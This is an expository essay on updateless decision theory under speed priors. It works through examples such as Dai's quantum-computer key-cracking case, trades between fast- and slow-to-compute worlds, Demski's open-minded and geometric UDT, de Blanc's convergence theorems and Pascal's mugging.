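An updateless agent's policy contains an instruction for what to do after eleven successes. Give the fast world with no fakes a weight of 1. Under S_Kt, the slow world then has a weight of 2^(−100), and the fast world with eleven fakes has a weight of 2^(−110). The world with no fakes outweighs both of these enormously, but the agent never sees eleven successes there, so this instruction has no effect on it. In the other two worlds together, building the quantum computer contributes

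2^(−100) × $2 million − 2^(−110) × $2 million,

while building the classical one contributes

2^(−100) × $1 million + 2^(−110) × $1 million.

The first amount is almost twice the second, so the best policy is to build the quantum computer after eleven successes. The original ratio of 2^100 to 1 still matters for choices that affect both kinds of world, such as whether to run an experiment.

Dai noted a more general form of this equivalence in November 2009. According to the summary in *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, an agent can take the same actions if it uses joint probabilities instead of conditional ones, although its beliefs can only get weaker. A joint probability here is the weight of a world together with everything observed so far. In the illustration, successes reduce the weight of the fast explanation from 1 to 2^(−110), while the weight of the slow one stays at 2^(−100).

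The ten-phase calculation described earlier would be too coarse for this instruction, so the agent has to calculate these tiny weights accurately, at least when it needs them.

### One rule for all the fakes

So far, each fake has needed its own 10 bits, but a single rule might produce all of them. If that rule took 60 bits, the fast world would stay ahead under S_Kt by 2^40 to 1, however many successes the agent saw. Under S, the 60 bits would divide the fast world's weight by 2^120, and the slow world would be ahead by 2^20 to 1.

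What the agent should then do depends on what the rule fakes. Suppose it produces correct answers by running a fast classical method. This is possible in Dai's example, because a $3 million classical computer can crack the key. The quantum computer would then crack the key too, so the agent should build it in either world. The rule could also stop working just before the agent tried to crack the key, but the program would need extra bits to specify when. If specifying "stop after the eleventh success" takes 7 bits, S_Kt gives the world where the rule stops 1/128 of the weight of the world where it never stops, so the agent would still build the quantum computer.

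Now suppose the rule only makes the agent see successes that never happened. Dai argued that utility should depend on external reality, because otherwise everyone would endlessly re-run simulations of their favourite experiences. An agent with such a utility function gains no utility from a hallucinated $4 million. It should keep building the classical computer, as Dai said, if the rule takes fewer than 100 bits under S_Kt or fewer than 50 under S.

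It is hard to say how short the rule could be, because it would have to pick out the agent, recognise observations of quantum computers, and keep the agent's memories and records consistent. A reader commenting on the essay *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* worries more broadly that a speed prior might favour worlds that compute a person's brain accurately at one moment and save time by approximating everything else. An agent that gave most of its weight to such worlds would have reason to distrust all its observations, including those of classical computers.

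### Larger machines

The slow world's running time would not stay fixed if engineers kept building larger quantum computers. If its program has to track every amplitude, each qubit added to the largest machine roughly doubles the running time. Suppose that the slow world starts 2^100 times slower, as before, and that each success comes from a machine with four more qubits than the last. Under S_Kt, each success then divides the fast world's weight by 2^10 and the slow world's by 2^4, so the slow world gains only a factor of 2^6:

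| Qubits added for each success | Successes needed under S_Kt | Successes needed under S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 4 | 17 | 7 |
| 10 | No number is enough | 10 |
| 20 | No number is enough | No number is enough |

These are the numbers of successes at which the slow world becomes at least as probable as the fast one. Repeated tests on one machine are more convincing. A hundred calculations of the same size take at most about a hundred times as long as one, which adds less than 7 bits to the slow world's penalty, while faking all of them adds 1,000 bits to the fast world's.

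However, success at one size is only partial evidence that a larger machine will work. Like program C, the slow world's program could include a 50-bit rule that makes quantum computers fail, here beyond the largest size seen so far. S_Kt favours such a limit when the next machine exceeds that size by more than 50 qubits, and S does so when it exceeds it by more than 100. An agent that had seen many successes with 1,000 qubits would trust a machine with 1,030 but expect one with 2,000 to fail. This is a weaker version of Dai's claim, because the agent doubts only machines much larger than those it has seen working.

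### Are the slow worlds really slow?

The essay *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* suggests another explanation for the successes, which is that classical computers may be able to do the same calculations efficiently. It imagines a person in a simulation who can control the computer running it. Before each further step of the simulation, the person makes the computer calculate a complicated quantum result by the fastest classical method. If that method is slow, later steps take much longer and get much less weight. The person's continued existence is therefore some evidence that the method is fast. The same argument applies to anyone who observes a quantum computer working, if their prior penalises classical running time.

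An agent that accepted this explanation would expect the quantum computer to crack the bank's key. It might also look for the fast classical method, which could make the classical computer the cheaper option. But the argument works only for an agent that is unsure about the mathematics, because an agent that could calculate S_Kt exactly would already know how long every program takes.

Another possibility is to leave the choice of reference machine open. *a computational complexity argument for many worlds* starts with a classical machine because it is simpler to specify. The proposal is to keep it if classical and quantum machines give our observations probabilities within a factor of about a billion of each other, but to switch eventually if overwhelming evidence shows that a quantum machine predicts better. This makes Finney's idea of testing the prior more definite.

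For example, a mixture could give a speed prior on a quantum machine one billionth of the total weight, or about 2^(−30), and a speed prior on a classical machine the rest. The slow world runs quickly on the quantum machine, so it now starts behind the fast world by a factor of only 2^30, rather than 2^100. With 10-bit fakes, three successes bring the slow world level under S_Kt, and two put it ahead under S. On Finney's interpretation, the mixture expresses uncertainty about which machine gives the right probabilities. On Dai's, the agent cares a little about worlds that only a quantum machine computes quickly.

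### Whether to run the experiment

All of this assumes that someone has already tested the quantum computers. Suppose instead that the person who wants the bank's key can first buy a test that reveals for certain whether a large quantum computer would work. If q is below 3/4, they would build the classical computer without the test. The test lets them build the quantum one in the worlds where it works, which saves $1 million, so the test is worth q × $1 million. If q is above 3/4, they would build the quantum computer without the test. The test then turns a $2 million loss into a $1 million profit in the worlds where the quantum computer fails, so the test is worth (1 − q) × $3 million.

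| Probability that the quantum computer works | Choice without a test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−100) | Classical | Less than 10^(−24) dollars |
| 0.1 | Classical | $100,000 |
| 0.75 | Either | $750,000 |
| 0.9 | Quantum | $300,000 |

In the illustration, an agent using S_Kt or S starts with a probability of about 2^(−100), so it wouldn't pay a cent. Real tests would be worth even less, since their results could be fake. After one success, the odds under S_Kt would still be 2^90 to 1 in favor of the fast world, so the agent would not change what it builds. The tests would have no value unless the agent planned at least eleven of them.

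Updating doesn't help here because the agent has no results to update on. An updating agent and an updateless agent do the same calculation with the same prior, so both decline the test. If other people run the tests, both will build the quantum computer after enough successes. If nobody else does, and quantum computers work, both will keep overpaying by $1 million for each bank key without finding out. On Finney's interpretation, they have a false belief that they see no reason to check. On Dai's, they are making no mistake, because they prefer to save the price of the test in the fast worlds.

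## Trades between fast-to-compute and slow-to-compute worlds

In the bank key example, eleven successful tests were enough for an agent using S_Kt to build the quantum computer. The world with no fakes outweighed the slow world by 2^100 to 1, but the instruction for what to do after eleven successes had no effect there. Suppose now that a predictor in the world with no fakes pays the agent one cent if it would build the classical computer even after eleven successes. The cent counts in full, while the $1 million that the agent gives up in the slow world has a weighted value of less than 10^(−24) dollars. The best policy is then to build the classical computer however many successes the agent sees, even if it is certain that the quantum computer works. With this predictor, Dai's claim that an agent with a speed prior should act as if large quantum computers were impossible holds whatever the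 test results.

### The calculation in steps

For a short list of worlds, an updateless agent can choose its policy in five steps:

1. List the possible worlds and what the agent would observe in each.
2. Give each world its weight under the prior.
3. List the policies. Each contains one instruction for every possible observation.
4. For each policy, work out the payoff in every world, including how any predictors there respond to the policy. Multiply each payoff by the world's weight and add up the results.
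5. Choose the policy with the highest total and follow it whatever happens.

Step 3 lists whole policies because choosing one instruction at a time can give a worse result. In an example from *Understanding Trust* by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then presses again, knowing that this is its second turn. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it considers only the second press and expects that it pressed red the first time, it will press red again. Comparing all four policies shows that it should press green both times.

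### Two trades at the same price

As an illustration, let the two programs compared earlier be the only worlds. F has 10 bits and takes about a thousand steps, while G has 8 bits and takes about a million. M puts G ahead by 4 to 1, S_Kt puts F ahead by 256 to 1, and S puts F ahead by 64 to 1. The agent can see which world it is in, and predictors offer it two trades with invented payoffs:

- Trade one: the agent can give up 1 unit of utility in F. If it would do so, a predictor in G gives it 100 units there.
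- Trade two: the agent can give up 1 unit in G. If it would do so, a predictor in F gives it 0.01 units there.

There are four policies. The totals below give the lighter world a weight of 1, so they are comparable only within a column:

| Policy | Payoff in F | Payoff in G | Total under M | Total under S_Kt | Total under S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accept trade one only | −1 | +100 | +399 | −156 | +36 |
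| Accept trade two only | +0.01 | −1 | −3.99 | +1.56 | −0.36 |
| Accept both | −0.99 | +99 | +395.01 | −154.44 | +35.64 |

Agents using M or S accept trade one and refuse trade two. An agent using S_Kt does the opposite. Both trades exchange 100 units of utility in G for 1 unit in F, but in opposite directions. An agent gives up utility in F if F has less than 100 times the weight of G, and gives up utility in G if F has more. Although S is a speed prior, it leads to the same choices as M because it penalises F's two extra bits twice.

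An agent that first updates on which world it is in refuses both trades. In F it gives G zero weight, so it sees trade one as losing 1 unit for nothing, and in G it sees trade two the same way.

Trade one is easier to arrange because G runs for so long that a predictor there could run all of F hundreds of times and watch what the agent does. A predictor in F has only a thousand steps, so it can't run G. It has to find out how the agent would respond to seeing G without computing the rest of G, perhaps by reading the instruction in the agent's stored policy. Worlds with agents in them would need much longer programs and far more steps, but would have the same problem. An agent that writes down its policy once and never changes it is therefore easier for predictors in fast worlds to predict, and so easier for them to trade with.

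### Paying every week

So far the agent has given up one unit, once. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case in which Omega comes back every week to ask for another $100, always because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have paid out $10,000 every week instead. Demski suspects that many people who would pay the first time will feel foolish by the hundredth week. But if utility is proportional to money, the updateless calculation doesn't change, and paying forever is a good policy whenever paying once is.

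The same is true of trade two. Suppose it recurs every week and the weights of F and G stay the same. After 20 years, an agent in G that uses S_Kt has given up 1,040 units, and its policy has earned 10.4 units in F. Each week adds 1.56 to the policy's total, so stopping never looks better. The agent would give up as much as 2.56 units a week. It has known since the first day that it is in G, but its calculation never uses that fact to reduce the weight of F, so further evidence can't make a difference.

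In Lizard World, another of Demski's examples, lizards reward any agent whose policy is to behave as an updating agent would. This resembles No-mega, which paid anyone who would refuse Omega. An agent whose prior gives Lizard World a 50 per cent chance will therefore refuse Omega on Earth if the lizards' reward is large enough. Under S_Kt, a Lizard World that was simple and fast to compute could have far more weight than Earth. Another world might reward the opposite behaviour, but the two would cancel out only if their weights and rewards happened to match.

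### Why the agent might be right to keep paying

When the agent in G learns where it is, it learns nothing that its calculation left out, because the calculation already included a world in which the agent gives something up and gets nothing back. Demski gives this argument to an imaginary critic, who says that an updateless agent departs from the best action in its own branch only for a good reason, namely the gain in other branches.

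The agent would not want to change its own policy either. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses a whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the world responds only to its behaviour. A policy that rewrites some of its later instructions produces the same behaviour as one that had the new instructions from the start, so it has the same value. An agent using S_Kt would therefore decline an offer to delete its instruction to accept trade two. However, the proof works for every prior, so it shows only that the agent is consistent.

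A thought experiment from 2007, which Dai later reposted in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, also supports acting for the sake of other worlds. A mad scientist has uploaded someone's mind to a computer and throws a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 extra copies of the person. He then asks whether it landed on 0 and supports the person's family if the answer is right. Of the 100 copies across the ten possible results, 91 are in the world where the die shows 0. Dai would still answer no, because this supports the family in nine worlds out of ten, even though most of the copies then give an answer that is wrong in their own world. He considers the weight of the outcomes that a choice affects and ignores where the person probably is. But the copies can't tell which world they are in and have to give the same answer everywhere, while the agent in G can tell and could give a different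 answer there.

### Why it might be a mistake

The agent may have chosen S_Kt because a computer can calculate it. That is a good reason to use the prior for forecasting, but hardly a reason to think that F is 256 times as likely or as important as G. If only G is real, the payments never benefit anyone. Demski answers the imaginary critic similarly, by distinguishing between a reason that comes from the prior and a good reason. The updateless argument shows that paying is best if the prior is right, and the examples that make updateless choice attractive assume that the prior is right, for instance by stipulating that the coin is fair.

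An agent that updates doesn't need such a good prior. Changing from M to S_Kt multiplies F's weight relative to G's by 1,024, but ten observations that are each twice as likely in G as in F would cancel this out. For an updateless agent facing trade two, the factor is permanent. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* argues that reasonable priors tend to reach agreement as evidence comes in, but that an updateless agent gives up this safeguard and may follow a bad strategy forever. Dai had a related worry in 2007, that an AI whose prior covers only computable worlds would keep denying that anything uncomputable exists, no matter what it observed.

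Whether the agent is making a mistake depends on what its weights mean. If they express how much it cares about each world, as Dai proposed, then what it gives up in G is like a gift to strangers, and knowing that it lives in G doesn't make this a mistake. If the weights are a convenient substitute for beliefs it could not compute, the agent is losing utility because of a shortcut and should look for a remedy before it commits.

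### Committing later

The simplest remedy is for the agent to learn something before it commits. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, updateless theorists disagree about how far back an agent's commitments should reach. In the strongest version, the commitments go back to before the agent existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. The version preferred in the essay starts around the time the agent comes into existence, or shortly afterwards, when it knows the basic facts.

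Suppose the agent commits only after seeing evidence that favours its actual world by a factor of four. In G, this evidence reduces F's lead under S_Kt from 256:1 to 64:1, so the agent refuses trade two and avoids the weekly losses. But if the agent is in F and uses S, the same amount of evidence increases F's lead from 64:1 to 256:1, so it refuses trade one, which it would have accepted at the start. Refusing saves it 1 unit in F but loses it 100 in G. With enough evidence, an agent that commits late refuses all such trades, so committing has no advantage over updating.

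How much an agent loses by waiting also depends on the predictor. In an example from Demski and colleagues, Omega has a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and lets the agent watch some practice tosses. Omega then tosses the coin once more. After heads, it asks the agent for $10, and after tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid after heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, the best policy is to estimate the bias from those tosses and pay unless the estimated chance of heads is above 10/11. After ten heads in a row, the estimate is 11/12, so the agent refuses. If Omega instead pays out with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay even after ten heads.

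With the first kind of predictor, an updateless agent already acts as if it had waited for the evidence, so it gains nothing by committing late. With the second kind, waiting changes what the agent does and makes it worse off, as judged by the original prior. The predictor in trade two is of the second kind, because it rewards the agent in F for what it would do in G.

### Mixing priors

An agent that can't decide between priors could give each a half share, as in the earlier mixture of classical and quantum reference machines. Adding the weights favours the prior with the mildest penalties, so the mixture isn't an even compromise. M never gives a world less weight than S_Kt does, so a half-and-half mixture of the two is always within a factor of two of M, and is just as impossible to compute. A mixture of S_Kt and S is close to S_Kt for the same reason, and puts F ahead by about 255 to 1.

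To give both priors a real say, the agent can first rescale each of them so that its weights for F and G add up to one:

| Half shares, after rescaling | F's lead over G | Trade accepted |
|---|---|---|
| M and S_Kt | 1.5 to 1 | One |
| M and S | 1.5 to 1 | One |
| S_Kt and S | 103 to 1 | Two |

In the first two mixtures, M keeps G's share of the total weight at 40 per cent or more, so the agent will never give up more than about 1.5 units in G to gain 1 in F. With S_Kt alone, it would give up as many as 256. In the last mixture, S_Kt determines the agent's choice by only a small margin, and the agent would switch to trade one if S had 53 per cent of the weight.

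An agent that has to compute its mixture can't include M, but it can include a prior with a milder penalty for running time. Dividing each program's weight by the fifth root of its running time, rather than by the running time itself, gives F and G equal weight. An equal mixture of this prior and S_Kt gives F about three times the weight of G, so the agent refuses trade two. The milder penalty helps less with very slow worlds. If two programs are equally long and one takes 2^1000 times as many steps, the faster one still gets 2^200 times the weight.

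The rescaling has a drawback too. Its effect depends on which worlds the agent includes, and a real prior includes infinitely many. The shares also become permanent. An agent that gives M and S_Kt half each never learns which was the better choice, and keeps trading at 1.5 to 1 forever.

### Leaving room for revision

Some researchers have looked for rules that let an agent change its prior for some reasons but not for others. The literature is small. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, last edited in May 2026, lists three essays. The earliest, *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023), describes an agent that revises its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked. The agent asks what weights it should have started with, given all the possibilities it now knows about, and then follows the best policy under those weights that is consistent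 with its past actions.

An agent with a speed prior could overlook a world by stopping its calculation too soon. F first appears in phase 20 of FAST and G in phase 28, so an agent that stopped after phase 25 would miss G. If it later discovered G, it could add G with the weight S_Kt assigns, but that would still be only 1/256 of F's weight, so the agent would still accept trade two. To stop the payments, it would have to revise the prior's penalty for computing time. Macé and colleagues think it plausible that agents should also reconsider their commitments when they discover better principles for choosing a prior, but they don't develop this idea.

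An agent that revises its prior in the way Macé and colleagues favor can be exploited, as they show with the game of Chicken. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves after the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare. At first she plans always to dare, and expects the predictor to foresee this and swerve. Then the predictor dares, and it occurs to her that some predictors might be crazy and dare whatever she does. If she decides that the chance of this should have been above one in ten, her best policy is to swerve. A normal predictor can exploit this by daring on purpose to give her the idea, so that she gets −1 instead of 0. But if she ignored the new possibility, she would crash into any predictor that really was crazy. Macé and colleagues prove that no rule can always avoid such exploitation and also always choose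 the best policy under the revised prior. They prefer an agent that chooses the best policy under the revised prior, even though it can be exploited.

Demski's 2024 essay considers a broader rule called Eventual Learning. The agent always acts on the evidence it had at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward. For example, in week 200 it might use what it knew in week 100, so if it had learned by week 100 that it was in G, it would stop accepting trade two. But an agent in F that used S would also eventually stop paying for trade one, so G would lose 100 units a week. An agent that foresaw this would want to lock in its current prior. Demski doesn't endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and uses it mainly to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn. One could instead keep ordinary updateless choice and look for a broad prior under which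 the agent comes to act as if it had learned. It is an open question whether such a prior exists, though S_Kt is not one if trade two can go on forever.

A narrower rule would let the agent learn only which prior is right. Demski imagines people who have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates but can't tell which is correct, and who build an AI that can. They would want the AI to find out which is correct and use it, since an updateless choice based on a mixture of the two might be disastrous by the standards of the correct prior. An agent unsure whether to use M or S_Kt could follow the same rule. It would remain updateless about coin tosses but learn which prior to use. This requires some fact that makes one of the priors correct. Finney thought that experiments could provide such a fact, while Dai saw the choice as only a matter of preference.

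### Letting the worlds bargain

In a later proposal, *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski treats the choice of policy as a negotiation between the hypotheses in the prior. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise, among the policies that leave no hypothesis worse off than under that fallback, it chooses the one that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains. This is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard method in game theory for dividing the benefits of cooperation.

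Let F and G be the two hypotheses. Each gets 0 under the fallback, because an updating agent refuses both trades. F would lose 1 unit from trade one alone, and G would lose 1 unit from trade two alone, so an agent following the bargain accepts neither trade by itself. Accepting both still leaves F down by 0.99. Now suppose that in trade two, giving up 1 unit in G brings 10 units in F. Accepting both trades then gives F a gain of 9 and G a gain of 99, so the agent following the bargain accepts both. An agent using S_Kt in the ordinary way would accept only the improved trade two, leaving F with 10 units and G with −1.

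The bargaining agent is still updateless, but it acts as if it had a different prior. Accepting both trades is the best policy for any prior that gives F between one tenth and 100 times the weight of G. Demski calls such a prior fair, in contrast to the honest prior the agent started with.

Such bargaining protects slow worlds from permanent losses, but it can also rule out the trades that first made updateless choice attractive. In Nesov's problem, the agent loses $100 in the tails world and gets nothing back there. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses to pay. If a single hypothesis includes the fair coin and both results, paying is a gain under that hypothesis, so the agent pays. The decision therefore depends on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. The method also fails when any gain under one hypothesis is an equal loss under another. The product of the gains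 is then always zero, so the agent has no reason to choose even a policy that would do better under all the other hypotheses.

In Demski's own example, a machine starts out thinking people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Whichever they value, they care about it equally in both possible worlds. The machine can easily observe which world it is in. Making whatever people value in each world has an expected value of 95, but making rainbows in both has an expected value of 100. An ordinary updateless machine therefore makes rainbows even when it knows people want puppies. Under the bargain, people who want puppies do at least as well as they would with an updating machine.

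One reader objected that if people really care about both worlds equally, the machine is right to make rainbows, since they take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed, if the equal odds fully describe what people want. The bargain is for cases where the odds express uncertainty about values that people have but can't yet state. The same distinction applies to a speed prior. If an agent is unsure how much slow worlds should count, the bargain protects it from a permanent loss in the world where it lives. But if it really cares 256 times as much about F as about G, the bargain makes it worse off. Even with the improved terms, it gives up 1 unit in F to gain 100 in G, a net loss of 156 by its own weights.

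## Long futures and very large payoffs

The longer a world lasts, the more steps it takes to compute, so a speed prior discounts the later part of every history, including the agent's own. Schmidhuber used this to predict how long our universe will last. An agent that chooses its policy once from such a prior gives less weight to benefits in the far future. The discount also limits the influence of tiny chances of enormous payoffs, though some payoffs grow too quickly for the limit to hold.

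### How long the universe should last

Under S_Kt and S, histories that need more than t steps have a combined weight of at most about 1/t. For example, suppose a 10-bit program prints one symbol per step and never stops. Ignoring other programs, S_Kt gives the first n symbols a weight of 2^(−10)/n and the first 2n symbols half of that. Because S_Kt is a semimeasure, we can read the missing half as the chance that the history ends between n and 2n symbols. Under M, the weight stays at 2^(−10) however long the history gets.

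Schmidhuber reaches the same conclusion from the phases of FAST. Each phase takes about twice as long as the one before and is half as likely, so the universe has at most a 50 per cent chance of continuing into the next phase. The chance that it lasts 2^n times longer than it has so far is then at most 2^(−n), and infinite futures have weight zero. Our universe is about 14 billion years old, so its chance of reaching 140 billion years is at most about one in ten, and its chance of reaching 14 trillion is at most about one in a thousand.

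These figures are based on the assumption that each moment takes about the same amount of computation. Schmidhuber considers this a reasonable guess, but notes that some expanding universes need more computation as they grow. If the computation needed for each moment were proportional to the volume of space, and the volume grew as the cube of the universe's age, computing the universe to twice its age would take 16 times as many steps in total, so its chance of lasting that long would be 1/16.

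The prediction fails if the early states were much harder to compute than the later ones. If the first instant took 99 per cent of all the steps so far, lasting ten times as long would add only 9 per cent to the total, and the chance of doing so would be 92 per cent. Schmidhuber mentions this exception, and concedes that the prediction differs from mainstream physics and is not verifiable. *The New AI* repeats the prediction without the exception.

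### A discount that falls slowly

A benefit in the far future counts only in histories that last long enough to include it. If we measure time in multiples of the universe's present age, a benefit at age t counts for about 1/t of its size. The table compares this with an exponential discount, which shrinks by the same factor in every period. Both give the same value at 10 times the present age:

| When a benefit of 1,000 units arrives | Value with the 1/t discount | Value with the exponential discount |
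|---|---|---|
| 10 times the present age | 100 | 100 |
| 100 times the present age | 10 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 times the present age | 1 | 10^(−108) |

The slow decline of the 1/t discount matters for benefits that continue. Suppose a policy produces one unit of benefit in every period equal in length to the present age. With the exponential discount, the whole future is worth about 3.9 units. With the 1/t discount, the stretch from 1 to 10 times the present age is worth 2.3 units, and each further tenfold stretch adds another 2.3, without end. A single distant benefit may be worth little, but together such benefits can outweigh everything that happens soon.

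### Why the agent keeps to its plan

Economists call discounts of this shape hyperbolic and associate them with people who change their minds. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a standard example. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. An agent that divides each payment by one plus the number of days it must wait makes the same switch. At first, it values the larger payment at $3.44 and the smaller one at $3.23. After 30 days, it values them at $55 and $100.

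The reversal happens because this agent always measures the delay from the present. Under a prior, the discount depends on the age of the world instead. Suppose the world is one day old at the start, so the payments arrive when it is 31 and 32 days old. Their values are again $3.23 and $3.44. When the world is 31 days old, an agent that updates rules out all the histories that ended earlier, which multiplies both values by 31. The smaller payment is now worth $100 and the larger one $106.56, so the agent still prefers to wait.

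Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plan in every environment exactly when its weights for the remaining dates stay proportional to the original ones. If the discount depends only on the delay from the present, only an exponential discount meets this condition. An agent that doesn't meet it can put off collecting a reward forever. In their example, the agent considers only the current step and the next one, and can always get a slightly larger reward by waiting.

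Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, studies people who discount the future partly because they may not live to see it. If they update correctly and their pure time preference is exponential, they keep to their plans. They also become more patient about distant choices if the risk of death falls with age. Under a speed prior, the risk that a history ends falls with age, from one half between ages 1 and 2 to about 1 per cent between ages 100 and 101. Human mortality rises after childhood, so Halevy also assumes that people do not know how frail they are and treat survival as evidence of good health. In GUESS, the unknown quantity is the budget of steps, and a world that has lasted a long time has probably drawn a large one.

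Lattimore and Hutter's theorem covers environments that respond only to what the agent has already done. Suppose instead that a predictor gives the agent 1 unit today if the agent would give up 900 units when the universe is 1,000 times its present age. By today's weights, that sacrifice counts as a loss of 0.9 units, so the trade looks worthwhile. An updating agent would refuse when the time came, because the 900 units would then count in full. The predictor foresees this and gives it nothing. The updateless agent gets its unit today and gives up the 900 if the universe lasts that long.

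### Unlimited payoffs under M

So far, each benefit has had a fixed size. If utility has no upper limit, an agent that uses M may be unable to compare policies. Suppose ten extra bits in a world's program can turn a payoff of N units into 10^N units. Those bits divide the world's weight by 1,024, but they raise a payoff of 100 to 10^100, and the next ten bits raise that to 10^(10^100). Each world adds more to the expected utility than the one before, so the sum does not converge.

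*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) shows that this problem is general. There, an agent gives an input to an unknown function and receives utility that depends on the output. It considers every computable function that fits what it has seen. The prior need not be computable, but each function's weight must have a positive lower bound that can be computed from the function's program. If the utility function is computable and unbounded, no input has a finite expected utility.

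De Blanc's proof uses the largest output that any of the first j programs gives for the chosen input. As j increases, this number exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc uses these outputs to construct infinitely many possible worlds whose payoffs exceed the inverse of their weights. Infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum then have a size of at least 1, so the sum cannot converge. Because the sum always converges for bounded utilities, a computable utility function has a convergent expected utility under such a prior exactly when it is bounded.

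Two years later, de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extended the result to whole policies. If utility depends on the agent's perceptions and has no computable limit in either direction, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. De Blanc suggests several ways out, the simplest of which is a bounded utility function. The agent could also consider fewer worlds, or use an uncomputable utility function such as the length of the shortest program for its perceptions, which is unbounded but has a finite expected value. A fourth option is to make utility depend on something other than perceptions, so that the theorem no longer applies.

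### How far the charge for running time helps

A speed prior does not meet the theorem's condition, because no computable rule can give a positive lower bound on each world's weight from its program. The weight depends on running time, and no computable rule limits how long a program may run before it prints an enormous number. Whether expected utility converges under a speed prior depends on how quickly utility can grow with running time.

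To check this, divide the histories into groups by the number of steps they need, with each group covering a doubling. Those that need between 2^k and 2^(k+1) steps have a combined weight of at most about 2^(−k). Multiplying this by the highest utility possible within 2^(k+1) steps limits what the group can add:

| Highest utility after t steps | Most that histories of 1,024 to 2,048 steps can add | Most that histories of about 1 to 2 million steps can add | Sum over all groups |
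|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of t | 0.04 | 0.001 | Less than 5 |
| t / log2(t) | 0.18 | 0.10 | Can be infinite |
| t | 2 | 2 | Can be infinite |
| t² | 4,096 | About 4 million | Can be infinite |
| 10^t | A number with 2,045 digits | A number with about 2.1 million digits | Can be infinite |

Utility that grows as the square root of running time, or as any other power below 1, is safe. Utility proportional to running time is the borderline case, and it fails for the same reason that GUESS has an infinite average running time. It corresponds to the policy that produced one unit per period, whose total value had no limit. Some utilities that grow more slowly than running time also fail, as the second row shows, because the amounts added by successive groups shrink too slowly.

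Lattimore and Hutter run into the same problem with hyperbolic discounts and suggest raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1. For a speed prior, this means dividing each program's weight by t^b instead of t, where t is the program's running time and b is slightly above 1. Utility proportional to running time then has a finite expected value.

No such power helps if a world can produce utility just by writing down a number. A program can write a 1 followed by a thousand zeros in about a thousand steps, so a speed prior reduces the weight of a world with a payoff of 10^1000 by a factor of only about 1,000. This matters if the agent values the score on a screen, because a short program can print a long number. If the agent values people's lives, and the world's program must compute each life separately, the payoff can grow no faster than in proportion to running time. De Blanc compares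 utility that depends on perceptions to caring about one's perception of one's family rather than about the family itself. With a speed prior, whether expected utility exists can depend on this difference.

Penalizing computation time more heavily would not keep expected utility finite for every utility function either. Suppose a computable prior gives some weight to every string, and group the histories by their beginning up to the first 1 (1, 01, 001 and so on). If the utility of each history is the inverse of the prior's weight on its beginning, each group adds 1 to the expected utility, which is infinite because there are infinitely many groups.

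### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's Mugging* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the best-known example of a tiny probability of an enormous payoff. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use powers from outside our simulated world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Even 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), more than seven trillion levels high, and 3^^^^3 is far larger. The threat is almost certainly false, but a short program can specify the number, so an agent that weights worlds only by program length finds the expected loss overwhelming.

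A payoff has to be very large to cause this trouble. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger insists that his powers are finite. Yudkowsky (2013) writes in *Pascal's Muggle* that this mugger offers a quintillion days of happiness, and that one can refuse simply by putting the chance that he is telling the truth below one in a quintillion. To outgrow the penalty for program length, a payoff needs something like an exponent on top of an exponent.

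A speed prior also charges for simulating the victims. Suppose that the ordinary world takes 2^200 steps, that one simulated life takes 2^80 steps, and that the world with an honest mugger needs 100 more bits. The table gives the expected number of lives saved by paying, with the weight of the ordinary world set to 1:

| Lives at stake | M | S_Kt | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6 × 10^(−31) |
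| 10^100 | 8 × 10^69 | About 1 million | 8 × 10^(−25) |
| 3^^^^3 | Practically 3^^^^3 | About 1 million | 8 × 10^(−25) |

Until the threat reaches about 2^120 lives, simulating them takes less time than computing the rest of the world, so their number hardly affects the weight. Beyond that point, doubling the number of lives halves the weight, so the expected number saved stops growing. With these figures, an agent using S refuses to pay. An agent using S_Kt pays because it expects to save a million lives for five dollars, but it would refuse if the honest mugger's world needed 150 extra bits.

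*Pascal's Muggle* discusses a similar penalty, which Yudkowsky credits to Robin Hanson. Only a few people can ever decide the fate of N others, so anyone's prior probability of being one of them should be about 1/N. Yudkowsky expects that combining this with a penalty for program length would make expected utility converge. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also proposes a prior probability that falls linearly, to limit what an agent can lose to muggers.

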